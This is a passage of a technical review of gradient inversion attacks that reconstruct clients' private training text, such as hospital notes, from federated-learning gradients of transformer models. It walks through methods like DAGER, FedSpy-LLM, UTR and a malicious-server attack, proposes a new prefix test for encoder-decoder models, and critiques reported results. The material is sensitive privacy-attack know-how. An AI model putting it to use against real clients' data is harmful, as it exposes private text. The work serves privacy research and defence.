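The cross-attention queries in the first decoder block may let the attacker test a target prefix without knowing the source. The decoder code that Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, provide runs masked self-attention first and uses the result as the queries for cross-attention. T5 follows the same order. In the first block, self-attention has only target embeddings to work with, so the vector that enters cross-attention is

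$$s_t^{(1)} = G(u_1, \dots, u_t)$$

This vector does not depend on $H$. The server knows the weights in $G$, so it can compute the vector for any prefix and check whether it lies in the span of the first block's cross-attention query gradient.

The attack would begin with the decoder's first self-attention layer, whose query gradient gives a list of the target words. The decoder's input begins with a fixed start marker that the attacker knows, so the search can start there. In the translation example, the attacker would append each listed word to the marker, run the result through masked self-attention and keep "Das" if its vector passes the second check. The attacker would then test "Das ist", "Das gut" and so on. This is DAGER's left-to-right search with the second check moved half a block earlier, and it should need a similar number of tests.

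The first token's query gradient in self-attention is zero, as in a decoder-only model, but here that token is the marker, which the attacker already knows. In cross-attention, the first position can attend to any source token, so its query gradient is generally nonzero.

The attack would still miss the last target token, but this costs the attacker no private text if that token is an end marker.

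The test has several possible weaknesses. The whole batch must contain fewer target tokens than the model's hidden dimension, and very short sources reduce the rank of the query gradient. The vectors have also passed through attention but not yet through a feed-forward network, and without that nonlinear step wrong prefixes may lie closer to the span. DAGER's cut-offs might then need adjusting, as they did when Kalikman and colleagues ran the attack on Gemma 3.

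If the test works, the attacker could recover target texts even in batches where the source search fails. When the attacker has both the source and target texts, the dependence on the source can help match them. In a batch of eight pairs, the attacker could run each of the 64 combinations through the first decoder block and check the result at the second. This would identify the real pairs, because a target's vectors should pass the check only with its own source.

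### Positions in T5 and BART

T5 and BART handle word positions differently, which affects how much an attacker learns from the first check. T5 leaves the embeddings alone and changes the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_{j-i}$$

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) describes $b_{j-i}$ as a learnable scalar that all layers share. Raffel and colleagues use 32 of these scalars per head. Each covers a range of distances, with wider ranges at longer distances, and a single scalar covers all distances beyond 128 tokens.

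In T5, the first check therefore gives a bag of source tokens from the encoder and a bag of target tokens from the decoder. A left-to-right search can put the target tokens in order, but the attacker has to search over possible orders for the source. A single source with ten different tokens has about 3.6 million possible orders, which is within DAGER's limit of ten million tests, but one with eleven has about 40 million.

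The distance numbers themselves may leak a little information if the client trains them. A distance that never occurs in the text does not affect the loss, so its gradient entry is zero. The attacker could estimate the length of the longest text from the largest distance with a non-zero entry, but less precisely for long texts because larger distances are grouped into wider ranges.

*BART* describes its model as the original Transformer architecture with a different activation function and initialisation. That architecture adds position vectors to both the source and the target embeddings. BART's released models learn these vectors, as BERT and GPT-2 do. The first check can therefore list the candidate words for each position in both texts, and if it leaves one candidate per position for a single source, that source needs only one whole-sentence test. However, position vectors can also make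 wrong words pass the first check by coincidence, which can't happen in T5.

### One table for source and target words

T5 has one vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces for its inputs and outputs. The model looks up both source and target tokens in the same table and uses that table again to score the next target word. Leaving out constant factors, the gradient of the row for token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E_v} = \sum_{i:\,\text{source}_i = v}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i} \;+\; \sum_{t:\,u_t = v}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e'_t} \;+\; \sum_t \big(p_t(v) - y_t(v)\big)\,h_t$$

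Here $e_i$ and $e'_t$ are the embeddings that enter the encoder and the decoder. The last sum is the same weight-tying term as in GPT-2, taken over the decoder's output positions.

FILM's simple test for non-zero rows again fails because of that term. An attacker could still look for unusually large rows, but the resulting list would mix source and target words. In translation, the attacker could separate most of them by language, but not words such as "die", which is both a German article and an English verb. In summarisation, many words appear in both texts, and the attacker could not tell from the list alone which text a word came from.

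BART's released models also use one table for all three purposes, so they have the same problem. The span check avoids it in both models because the encoder and the decoder have separate attention weights, so the attacker gets a separate word list for each.

FILM would have another difficulty with the source text, because the decoder of T5 or BART predicts target words given a source, and neither model learns to predict the source from left to right. The attacker would need a separate language model, as with BERT.

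### Training on text with gaps

The two models also divide private text differently between source and target when a client continues their pre-training on its own documents. T5's pre-training task moves 15% of the tokens from the source to the target. Raffel and colleagues give the example "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." The source lacks "for inviting" and "last", and the target consists of those words with markers between them.

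BART's task also starts with a corrupted document, but its target is the complete original. If the first-block prefix test works, a left-to-right search of the target would recover the whole document from BART but only about 15% of it from T5. The other 85% is in T5's encoder, where the attacker has to test whole sentences.

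## How well have encoder-decoder models been inverted in experiments?

Very few published attacks target a full-size encoder-decoder model. FedSpy-LLM (Meerza and colleagues, April 2026) reconstructs text from the gradients of T5. Its best ROUGE-1 score on T5 was 59.9, on batches of 16 short sentences. However, many of its T5 scores are exact multiples of its BERT scores, which makes them weak evidence about the architecture. GI-DQA (2025) reconstructs scanned invoices from the gradients of Donut, a document question-answering model. It recovered 70% of the words exactly, but the attacker already had the blank form, the question and the answer.

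Kalikman and colleagues did not test TIGER on an encoder-decoder model, and the papers on LAMP, FILM and DAGER include no such tests. Deng and colleagues tested TAG on a tiny encoder-decoder model but report no average scores for it.

### Ratings by architecture

Meerza and colleagues rate the main attacks on each architecture. BGP is the attack on BERT's pooler layer.

| Attack | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
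|---|---|---|---|
| DLG, TAG, LAMP | high | medium | low |
| BGP | high | not applicable | low |
| FILM | low | high | medium |
| DAGER | medium | high | low |
| FedSpy-LLM | high | high | high |

Meerza and colleagues define a rating as relative performance across architectures, so each row compares an attack with itself. They report T5 scores only for DAGER and FedSpy-LLM, so no measurements support the encoder-decoder ratings for DLG, TAG, LAMP, BGP and FILM. BGP's rating is especially odd because they mark the attack as not applicable to decoders on the grounds that decoders have no pooler, but T5 has no pooler either.

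The other two columns can be checked against scores in the same paper. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for batches of four CoLA sentences.

| Attack | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | 35.3 | 21.1 |
| TAG | 35.3 | 31.8 |
| LAMP | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| FILM | 43.9 | 39.5 |
| DAGER | 90.3 | 100 |
| FedSpy-LLM | 91.6 | 94.3 |

The ratings for DLG, TAG, LAMP and DAGER at least rank the architectures in the right order, but FILM's do not, because FILM scored higher on the architecture where it is rated "low".

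FILM should not have worked on BERT in this setup. Meerza and colleagues assume that clients freeze their embedding tables, which removes FILM's word list, and BERT doesn't predict next words, which FILM's beam search needs. The settings they give for FILM, 90,000 iterations with a decaying learning rate, suit training a model rather than a beam search, so it is unclear what produced the FILM scores.

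The gap between LAMP's scores on the two models is also much smaller than in *DAGER*, where LAMP scored about five times as high on BERT as on GPT-2 for the same dataset and batch size.

The low rating for DAGER on encoder-decoder models comes with an argument about cost. Meerza and colleagues write that the interplay of encoder and decoder states greatly enlarges the search, but they give no formula for it. Their formula for encoders, $V^P$, already overstates DAGER's search, which grows as $B^P$ on BERT. Neither formula fits T5, where any source token in the batch could stand at any position. For 16 source texts of ten tokens each, the three counts are

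$$B^P = 16^{10} \approx 10^{12}, \qquad (BP)^P = 160^{10} \approx 10^{22}, \qquad V^P = 32{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{45}$$

The middle count applies to T5's source and far exceeds DAGER's limit of ten million tests, so a complete search would be infeasible at this size. The obstacle is T5's encoder rather than its cross-attention.

### How FedSpy-LLM works

FedSpy-LLM is a gradient-matching attack that borrows DAGER's span as a guide. It first recovers the tokens without their order, then sorts them.

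#### Recovering the tokens

The attack starts from dummy embeddings and adjusts them until their gradient resembles the client's. Its distance is LAMP's cosine distance with a weight for each layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\cos(g_j, g'_j)\,\lVert g_j\rVert_1$$

Here $g_j$ and $g'_j$ are the client's gradient and the dummy gradient for layer $j$, and $l$ is the number of layers. Layers where the client's gradient is large count for more.

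The guide comes from the query gradient of the first block, whose columns span the client's token vectors. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors covering that span. For a dummy vector $x'$, the attack adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \lVert UU^{\top}x' - x'\rVert$$

which is the distance DAGER uses to accept or reject candidates. Meerza and colleagues multiply it by 0.4. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a dummy vector at $(1,1,0)$ would add 0.46 to the loss, and any point in the client's plane would add nothing. Gradient matching therefore has to rule out blends of real embeddings, which also lie in that plane.

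The dummy embeddings tended to grow during optimisation, as they had in LAMP. FedSpy-LLM therefore keeps every coordinate within the real embedding table's range for that dimension.

Once the batch has as many tokens as the model has dimensions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ is zero for every vector and only plain gradient matching remains.

#### The null-space penalty

When clients train with LoRA or adapters, their gradients cover fewer directions, and many different embeddings fit those gradients equally well. For this case, FedSpy-LLM adds a third term, $0.2\,\lVert P_{\mathcal N}\,x'\rVert^2$, where $P_{\mathcal N}$ projects onto the null space, which Meerza and colleagues describe as the directions that do not affect the gradient.

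This term may give the attacker no new information. If the null space is the orthogonal complement of the gradient's span, then $P_{\mathcal N}\,x' = x' - UU^{\top}x'$ and the penalty is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ squared, so it would only strengthen the pull towards the span.

#### Putting the tokens in order

FedSpy-LLM then builds the sentence one position at a time, which Meerza and colleagues call sequence order calibration. It tries every recovered token in the first position, computes the gradient for each, and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. It then repeats this for the next position with the remaining tokens, so a 12-token sentence takes $12 + 11 + \dots + 1 = 78$ gradients. Meerza and colleagues describe the procedure for one sentence and don't explain how it divides a batch's tokens among sentences.

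Their justification depends on next-word prediction, where the loss has one term per position and each term depends only on the words so far. The gradient of a correct prefix is therefore a partial sum of the full gradient. They argue that this partial sum usually points in roughly the same direction as the full gradient, provided the later terms don't counteract it. This is a plausible heuristic, although they present it as a theorem.

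The argument doesn't apply to a classifier, whose loss has a single term for the whole sentence. Meerza and colleagues write that the attacker must first convert the model to next-word prediction. An honest-but-curious server can do this to its own copy, but the client's gradient still comes from classification. Even so, they report that ordering the tokens raised ROUGE-2 from 8.3 to 63.2 on BERT for batches of four film reviews.

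In an encoder-decoder model, the loss has one term per target word, and each term depends on the entire source. An attacker who has the source could therefore use the argument to order the target words. The argument gives no way to order the source words, because no term depends on only the beginning of the source. The ordering experiment covered BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, but not T5.

Labels are a further difficulty. For next-word prediction, FedSpy-LLM uses each next token of the dummy text as the label, and for classification it estimates the labels from the final layer. Neither method covers translation pairs, where the attacker needs a dummy source and a separate dummy target.

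### What the T5 experiment found

Meerza and colleagues attacked the pre-trained base version of T5 on two-class classification with CoLA and Rotten Tomatoes, and on next-word prediction with notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

| Dataset | Attack | 16 texts | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | DAGER | 45.0 / 24.5 | 16.8 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
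| CoLA | FedSpy-LLM | 59.9 / 49.2 | 40.9 / 27.1 | 30.7 / 21.5 | 21.4 / 11.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DAGER | 10.7 / 1.4 | 6.5 / 0 | 4.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | FedSpy-LLM | 39.0 / 21.3 | 37.0 / 24.5 | 20.5 / 16.4 | 16.7 / 7.1 |
| MIMIC-III | DAGER | 5.6 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MIMIC-III | FedSpy-LLM | 21.5 / 15.2 | 20.8 / 9.7 | 9.2 / 1.7 | 8.2 / 0 |

FedSpy-LLM beat DAGER in every case, but calling its scores "high" overstates them. In the same experiment, it did worse on T5 than on BERT or GPT-2 for every dataset and batch size.

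All the T5 results are for 16 or more texts, although DAGER could have searched a single short source completely. The BERT experiments do include small batches. On CoLA and Rotten Tomatoes, DAGER beat FedSpy-LLM with one or two sentences, and FedSpy-LLM did better with four or more. With eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, FedSpy-LLM scored 61.9 and DAGER 32.3.

Meerza and colleagues do not state whether the attacks recovered T5's source, its target or both, and they report one set of scores per run. In the two classification tasks the private sentence was presumably the source, in which case the experiment mainly tested T5's encoder. The hospital notes could have been the source or the target.

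They don't describe any changes to DAGER for T5 either. The cut-offs they list are the ones *DAGER* used on GPT-2 and BERT. DAGER did slightly better on T5 than on BERT, though it should have done worse, because its method for encoders relies on position vectors, which T5 lacks.

The results on hospital notes are also hard to interpret. The attacks used up to 256 tokens of each note, so a batch of 16 could contain 4,096 tokens, more than five times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 base, BERT base or T5 base. DAGER should recover almost nothing from a batch that large, but its ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 was 71.2. Much shorter notes would explain this score, but the paper doesn't give their typical length.

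### Scores in fixed proportion

The T5 scores have a more serious problem, which appears when they are compared with the scores on the other models. These are FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 scores on CoLA.

| Sentences per batch | GPT-2 | BERT | T5 | GPT-2 ÷ BERT | T5 ÷ BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2 | 66.6 | 59.9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 63.6 | 45.4 | 40.9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 47.7 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
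| 128 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

The pattern extends beyond this table. For batches of 16, 32 and 64, the GPT-2 score divided by the BERT score is 1.4 on CoLA, 1.6 on Rotten Tomatoes and 1.8 on MIMIC-III. These ratios are the same for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, so all 27 BERT scores can be calculated from the GPT-2 scores to the last printed digit. Half of FedSpy-LLM's 36 scores on T5 are 0.9 times the BERT score. Where DAGER's BERT score is not zero, its T5 score is 1.1 times as high in 16 of 17 cases and zero in the other.

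Separate experiments on random batches would not normally give constant ratios between scores. Meerza and colleagues do not mention the pattern, and its cause is unknown. Until someone reruns the experiment, these scores can't count as independent measurements of three architectures.

Other entries also conflict. For 16 CoLA sentences on GPT-2, DAGER scores 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 but 63.7 on ROUGE-L. A short sentence with every word and word pair right is almost certainly in the right order, so ROUGE-L should be close to 100. FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-L in the same comparison is also 63.7, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Elsewhere in the paper, FedSpy-LLM scores 91.2 and 86.3 on the smallest GPT-2 with 32 and 64 CoLA sentences, but in the comparison of architectures those scores are DAGER's and FedSpy-LLM has 63.6 and 47.7.

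### Is the architecture to blame?

The low ratings are probably due more to the attacks than to the architecture, because the earlier attacks weren't designed to handle both a source and a target text. TAG and LAMP would need a dummy target as well as a dummy source, and DAGER would have to apply its encoder procedure to the encoder and its decoder procedure to the decoder.

No one appears to have published a test of that. An attacker could also try TIGER's encoder version on the source text and the first-block prefix test on the target text. If attacks adapted in this way did poorly, that would be much better evidence that encoder-decoder models resist inversion.

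### Translation and document models

There appear to be no published gradient inversion results for translation or speech recognition models, or for BART as a text model. *Federated Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) tests privacy in a related system whose clients share stored memory entries, each pairing a vector with a word, instead of gradients. The attacker trains a six-layer decoder to turn those entries back into sentences, so the test measures how much the stored vectors reveal.

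*Gradient Inversion of Multimodal Models* (Ben Hemo, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) tests the gradient inversion attack GI-DQA on two models that answer questions about scanned documents. One, Donut, has an image encoder and BART's decoder, which receives the encoded page through cross-attention. The other, LayoutLMv3, is a single transformer that takes image patches and words together, so it is not an encoder-decoder model.

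The attacker matches gradients, as in DLG, but adjusts the pixels of a page instead of word embeddings. Ben Hemo and colleagues added terms that favour smooth, grey images with sharp letter edges, and gave these terms the most weight early in the run. They assumed that the attacker has the blank template of the form, so only fields such as names and addresses are missing. They tested the attack on 395 invoices from 90 templates by running text recognition on the reconstructed images and counting the words that matched exactly.

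| Attack | Donut | LayoutLMv3 |
|---|---|---|
| DLG | 0% | 1.1% |
| APRIL, an attack on image transformers | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| GI-DQA | 70.1% | 82.1% |

The two models differ in much more than cross-attention, so the gap between 70.1% and 82.1% says little about it.

In Donut, the source is the page and the target is the question and answer, which the decoder processes. GI-DQA therefore recovers the source using a known target. Exact recovery fell to 1% or less when the attacker lacked the question, the answer or both. Ben Hemo and colleagues suggest extracting both texts first with an attack such as DAGER, but in their successful runs the attacker already had the correct texts. The meaning of the text didn't matter, as recovery was 71.9% when they replaced the question and answer with random tokens that the attacker also knew.

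Most of the information useful for reconstructing the page came from the gradients of layers that process the image before it is combined with the text. With only the gradients from later layers, the attack on Donut was slower and less accurate, and the attack on LayoutLMv3 failed. This fits the equations for cross-attention, which imply that the source is easiest to recover from the encoder's own gradients.

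The most direct evidence on cross-attention comes from attacking Donut at different points in training. Exact recovery fell from about 70% at the start to below 10% by the 30th iteration. Ben Hemo and colleagues attribute the drop to the decoder's attention, which covers broad areas of the page early on and later concentrates on the part with the answer, so the gradient contains less about everything else. Their attention maps for a date on an invoice show this narrowing. But gradients also shrink as a model learns, which lowered TAG's scores on a fine-tuned BERT with no cross-attention, and the Donut experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

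Batch size limited GI-DQA most. It recovered 49.6% of the words of one document when the batch held two, and 0.7% when the batch held four.

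## How much depends on the training setup rather than the architecture?

Most of the attacks so far used the gradient of every weight in the model, computed in a single step. Clients that fine-tune large models often send much less, or send the result of many steps. These choices can change an attack's score more than switching from an encoder to a decoder. In experiments by Meerza and colleagues, for example, DAGER recovered batches of four CoLA sentences perfectly when clients trained all of Llama 2, but its ROUGE-1 fell to 48.7 when they used a form of LoRA.

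### LoRA replaces the model's width with its own rank

With a LoRA correction to the frozen weights $W$, the queries become $Q = Z(W + A_1A_2)$, where $A_1$ has $r$ columns and $A_2$ has $r$ rows. The chain rule gives the two gradients that the client sends:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_1} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}\,A_2^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_2} = A_1^{\top}Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}$$

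The gradient for $A_1$ still mixes the client's token vectors, so DAGER's span check works on it. But it has only $r$ columns, so the batch can hold at most about $r$ tokens, while full training allows almost $d$. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives typical ranks of 1 to 64. At 21 words per film review, and counting each word as one token, a rank of 64 allows a batch of three reviews, compared with 195 for the full gradient of Llama 2.

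Too many tokens also make the check fail differently under full training and LoRA. Under full training, every candidate passes once a batch has more than $d$ tokens. Under LoRA, the correct words fail once a batch has more than $r$ tokens, because the span is too small to contain the real vectors.

Low-rank fine-tuning removes most of the advantage that wide models give an attacker. GPT-2 and Llama 2 differ more than fivefold in width, but with a rank of 16 an attacker can recover at most 16 directions from the gradient of each matrix $A_1$ in either model. Concatenating the gradients from the query, key and value corrections might help a little, because all three mix the same token vectors.

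LoRA normally starts with $A_2$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A_1$ exactly zero in the first step and keeps its rank low for a few more. *DAGER* avoids this by training Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews for three epochs before the attack, with a LoRA rank of 256. The attack then scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2. The paper's description of the experiment gives a batch size of 4, but the table of scores has a default of 16. Four is more plausible, because 16 reviews would contain well over 256 tokens, exceeding the rank.

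An honest-but-curious server loses nothing by waiting, since it sees every round. It could also use the gradient for $A_2$ from the first step. That gradient mixes the vectors $zA_1$, which are the token vectors reduced to $r$ numbers. The server knows $A_1$, so it can reduce the whole vocabulary in the same way and check tokens in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$. More wrong tokens would probably pass this check.

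### UTR and bottleneck adapters

Some clients train small extra layers, such as bottleneck adapters, instead of LoRA corrections. A bottleneck adapter shrinks each vector to a smaller width, applies an activation function and expands it again. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called UTR for models with one such adapter after the embedding layer and others between the transformer blocks.

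For each unit in the adapter's shrinking layer, UTR divides the gradient of the weights by the gradient of the bias, which gives a weighted average of the token vectors that activated the unit. It then keeps the vocabulary tokens whose vectors lie in the span of these averages. Dividing each gradient by a number doesn't change the span, so this is essentially DAGER's first check on a different layer, with the bottleneck width as the limit.

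The attack then builds sentences from the surviving words by beam search. It rejects candidates with immediate repetitions, grammatical errors or little semantic coherence, and checks the rest against the gradient of the next adapter.

With the bottleneck at half the model's width, UTR scored at least 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for batches of one to eight sentences on BERT base, GPT-2 large and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On Qwen, its scores stayed at 100 for batches of up to 128 sentences. The next table shows where it failed on GPT-2 large with a bottleneck of 640. The word counts are based on the average sentence lengths that Chen and colleagues report.

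| Dataset | Sentences | Words in the batch | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 128 | about 990 | 100 |
| SST-2 | 32 | about 610 | 100 |
| SST-2 | 64 | about 1,220 | 0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | about 670 | 100 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | about 1,340 | 0 |

The number of tokens explains UTR's results better than causal attention does. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's causal attention makes large batches harder. But UTR did not fail on Qwen2.5, which also has a causal mask, although they list it as bidirectional.

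Even so, the attack should have failed sooner. A bottleneck of 640 can't span the vectors of 990 words, yet the attack in the table breaks down closer to GPT-2 large's full width of 1,280. Repeated words don't explain this, because after one transformer block the same word has a different vector in each sentence. A loose cut-off might explain it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues found that a strict cut-off made the attack collapse on large batches.

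The BERT result is also hard to explain. UTR's pseudocode extends a sentence one word at a time and drops any prefix that fails the second check. On BERT, even a correct prefix should fail that check, as it would in DAGER. Chen and colleagues instead write that bidirectional attention lets the attacker reconstruct the full text in one step, but they don't explain how the attack finds that text among all possible sentences.

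The comparison with earlier attacks shows little, because the LAMP scores and the DAGER scores on BERT are identical to those that *DAGER* reports for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also ran only the first two transformer blocks of each model, to fit the experiments on one graphics card.

### MineGrad: a server that plants its own weights

In MineGrad, Sami and colleagues get around LoRA's rank limit by dropping the assumption that the server is honest but curious. Their server sends clients a tampered pretrained model and tampered LoRA matrices, so the attack is not directly comparable with the others.

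The server gives each position in the text two coordinates of its own and writes very large values there, through the position vectors. It sets the attention weights so that each token attends almost only to itself, and it sets the feed-forward weights to zero, so the token vectors pass through the blocks almost unchanged. The last block averages them, and the classifier reads the average. In each target block the server sets $A_1$ to zero and puts single ones in $A_2$, which is the reverse of the usual LoRA start. Each one selects a position. For column $n$ of $A_1$, the gradient is then

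$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_1[:,n]} \approx c\; y_{t(n)}$$

where $y_{t(n)}$ is the vector of the token at the selected position and $c$ is a number the server can work out. The server divides by $c$, subtracts the position vector and looks up the word. If the client's example belongs to the class that the tampered classifier favours, the gradient is near zero, and the server has to try another class in the next round.

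Each block reveals $r$ tokens, so the attacker can spread a sentence over several blocks. With rank $r = 4$, four blocks were enough to recover 16 tokens. On 100 texts from each of five datasets, ROUGE-L was 100 for BERT base and both sizes of RoBERTa, and between 91 and 94 for BERT large. On GPT-2, Sami and colleagues recovered more than 99% of the tokens. The causal mask hardly matters because the server removes almost all mixing between tokens until the last block, and the last position in GPT-2 can attend to every earlier token.

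With 32 tokens per text, recovery on RoBERTa base fell to about 79%, though also tampering with the embedding table improved results on longer texts. When texts are batched, the gradient gives only the average embedding at each position, and the attacker picks the vocabulary tokens most similar to it. This method recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens in batches of 8 and 42% to 52% in batches of 64, but it doesn't show which sentence each token came from.

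### Adapter scores on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2

Meerza and colleagues compared attacks on clients that used either SLoRA, a version of LoRA with a better starting point for federated training, or FedAdapter, which adds larger and deeper adapters as training proceeds. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for batches of four CoLA sentences.

| Model | Attack | All weights | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
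| BERT | DAGER | 90.3 | 61.2 | 39.1 |
| BERT | FedSpy-LLM | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | DAGER | 100 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 | FedSpy-LLM | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | DAGER | 100 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | FedSpy-LLM | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Under full training, both attacks do worst on BERT. With SLoRA, they do best on BERT and worst on Llama 2, the widest model. That would fit the idea that a small rank cancels the benefit of width, but the experiment has the same problem as the T5 results. For five weaker attacks, including TAG and LAMP, all ten ROUGE-1 scores on GPT-2 with the two adapter methods are 0.9 times the corresponding BERT scores after rounding. The DAGER and FedSpy-LLM scores don't follow this pattern.

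### Several local steps

Under FedAvg, local training steps don't affect DAGER's first check if the embedding table stays frozen, but they weaken the second because it depends on the first block's weights, which change during those steps.

*DAGER* measured the effect on GPT-2 with a client that held 16 film reviews. By default, the client trained for ten epochs in batches of four at a learning rate of 0.0001. Each row of the table changes one of these settings, and the scores are ROUGE-2.

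| Setting changed | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2: 98.0 | 5: 96.8 | 10: 94.7 | 20: 95.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001: 99.8 | 0.00005: 99.6 | 0.0001: 94.7 | 0.0005: 82.2 |
| Small-batch size | 2: 92.3 | 4: 94.7 | 8: 98.2 | 16: 99.8 |

The learning rate had the largest effect, while doubling the epochs, which raised the number of steps from 40 to 80, made no clear difference. *DAGER* notes that rates of 0.001 and above are usually too high for the model to converge, so clients can't raise the rate much further to protect themselves.

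Training in small batches does not relax the limit on tokens. The weight change sums contributions from everything the client trained on, so the number of tokens in the whole local dataset has to fit within the model's width. The tokens in several hundred phone messages would exceed GPT-2's width of 768 dimensions even if the phone processed four messages at a time.

Taking several local steps could even help an attacker against LoRA. $A_2$ is no longer zero after the first step, so $A_1$ starts to change in the second, and the first update the client sends already contains some of the token vectors' span. The change in $A_1$ would be small at ordinary learning rates, and rounding error might hide part of it.

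### Classification or next-token prediction

The training task affects DAGER much less than it affects gradient matching, which needs the labels. On GPT-2 with batches of 32 film reviews, ROUGE-1 was 98.0 for classification and 99.6 for next-token prediction. Fine-tuning the classifier for two epochs before the attack gave 96.4, a difference within the margin of error. With 64 reviews, all three setups scored below 3 because the batch had too many tokens.

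The training task also determines which layers are useful to an attacker. In a classifier's last block, the query gradient has only one direction per sentence, whereas in next-token prediction nearly every position contributes one. So if a client trained only the last block, an attacker would learn much less from a classifier's query gradient than from a language model's.

### Gradients from part of the model

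An attacker does not need the gradient of the whole model. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) ran LAMP's code on BERT but compared only selected parts of the gradient. One transformer block contains 6.47% of BERT base's weights, and a single query, key, value or attention-output matrix contains 0.54%.

On single CoLA sentences, the gradient of one middle block (blocks 6 to 9) worked about as well as the full gradient. So did the gradients of a few single matrices, including the query matrix of block 5 and the key matrices of blocks 4 and 8. The next table gives results for parts of the first block on single SST-2 sentences. The client added noise to these gradients, but so little that it gave almost no privacy.

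| Gradient available | Share of weights | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 80.6 | 39.0 |
| All of block 1 | 6.47% | 64.2 | 31.3 |
| Query matrix, block 1 | 0.54% | 69.8 | 35.8 |
| Attention output matrix, block 1 | 0.54% | 52.0 | 10.5 |

The query matrix alone did slightly better than the whole block containing it, but each score averages only ten sentences, so the difference may be due to chance.

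Such a small part of the gradient can be enough because it can contain more independent numbers than the attacker has unknowns. A ten-token sentence gives the attacker $10 \times 768 = 7{,}680$ unknowns in BERT base. Its query gradient is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 10, which has up to $10 \times (768 + 768 - 10) = 15{,}260$ independent numbers, about twice the number of unknowns. The rank-one query gradient in a classifier's last block has far fewer, which may partly explain why the middle blocks leaked more than the last ones.

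Li and colleagues tested only BERT and related models, on classification, with at most four sentences per batch. Gradient matching does much worse on GPT-2 even with the full gradient, so their result may not hold for decoders.

The search attacks are designed to use only a small part of the gradient. On Llama 2, DAGER needs the gradients of two query matrices, which together hold about 0.5% of the weights. UTR and TIGER also work from part of the gradient. Freezing most of a model therefore protects the text only if the frozen part includes the matrices an attack uses, or if the remaining gradients have too low a rank for the attack to work.

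### How the tokeniser splits words

The span check depends on the number of tokens, and tokenisers split the same sentence differently. In an example from Chen and colleagues, BERT's tokeniser breaks "deceived" into three pieces, whereas GPT-2 has one token for it. "The child was never deceived." therefore has six tokens in GPT-2 but eight in BERT, or ten with the markers at the start and end of the sentence. With a LoRA of rank 8, the sentence fits in GPT-2 but not in BERT, because of the tokeniser rather than attention.

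Tokenisers split specialist words more often, so a reconstruction can get part of a word right. Meerza and colleagues show a hospital note that FedSpy-LLM reconstructed with "sepsis" as "sep and is" and the name "olivero" as "oliver". ROUGE counts both as errors, but a reader could still guess the diagnosis and most of the name. Models with different tokenisers can therefore get different ROUGE scores for similar leaks, particularly on medical text.

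Vocabulary size seems to have little effect on attacks that use the span. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and number of layers, but Llama 3.1's vocabulary is four times as large. FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 on CoLA differed by about one point between the two models at batch sizes of 1, 8, 32 and 64.

### What else differs between BERT, GPT-2, Gemma and T5

The main comparisons of architectures in this literature also change several other things at once.

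| Model | Attention | Word positions | Vocabulary | Task in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | bidirectional | added to the embeddings | 30,522 | classification |
| GPT-2 base | causal | added to the embeddings | 50,257 | classification |
| Gemma 3 4B | causal | rotary, inside attention | about 262,000 | next-token prediction |
| EmbeddingGemma | bidirectional | rotary, inside attention | about 262,000 | classification with random labels |
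| T5 base | bidirectional source, causal target | distance scores, inside attention | 32,000 | classification and next-word prediction |

BERT and GPT-2 are the best-matched pair. Besides the attention mask, they differ in their tokenisers, top layers and normalisation. These other differences may affect TAG and LAMP but hardly matter to DAGER's span check on small batches, so DAGER's scores on the two models come closest to isolating the mask's effect.

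Gemma 3 and EmbeddingGemma share a position scheme, but task and size confound the comparison of TIGER's scores on them.

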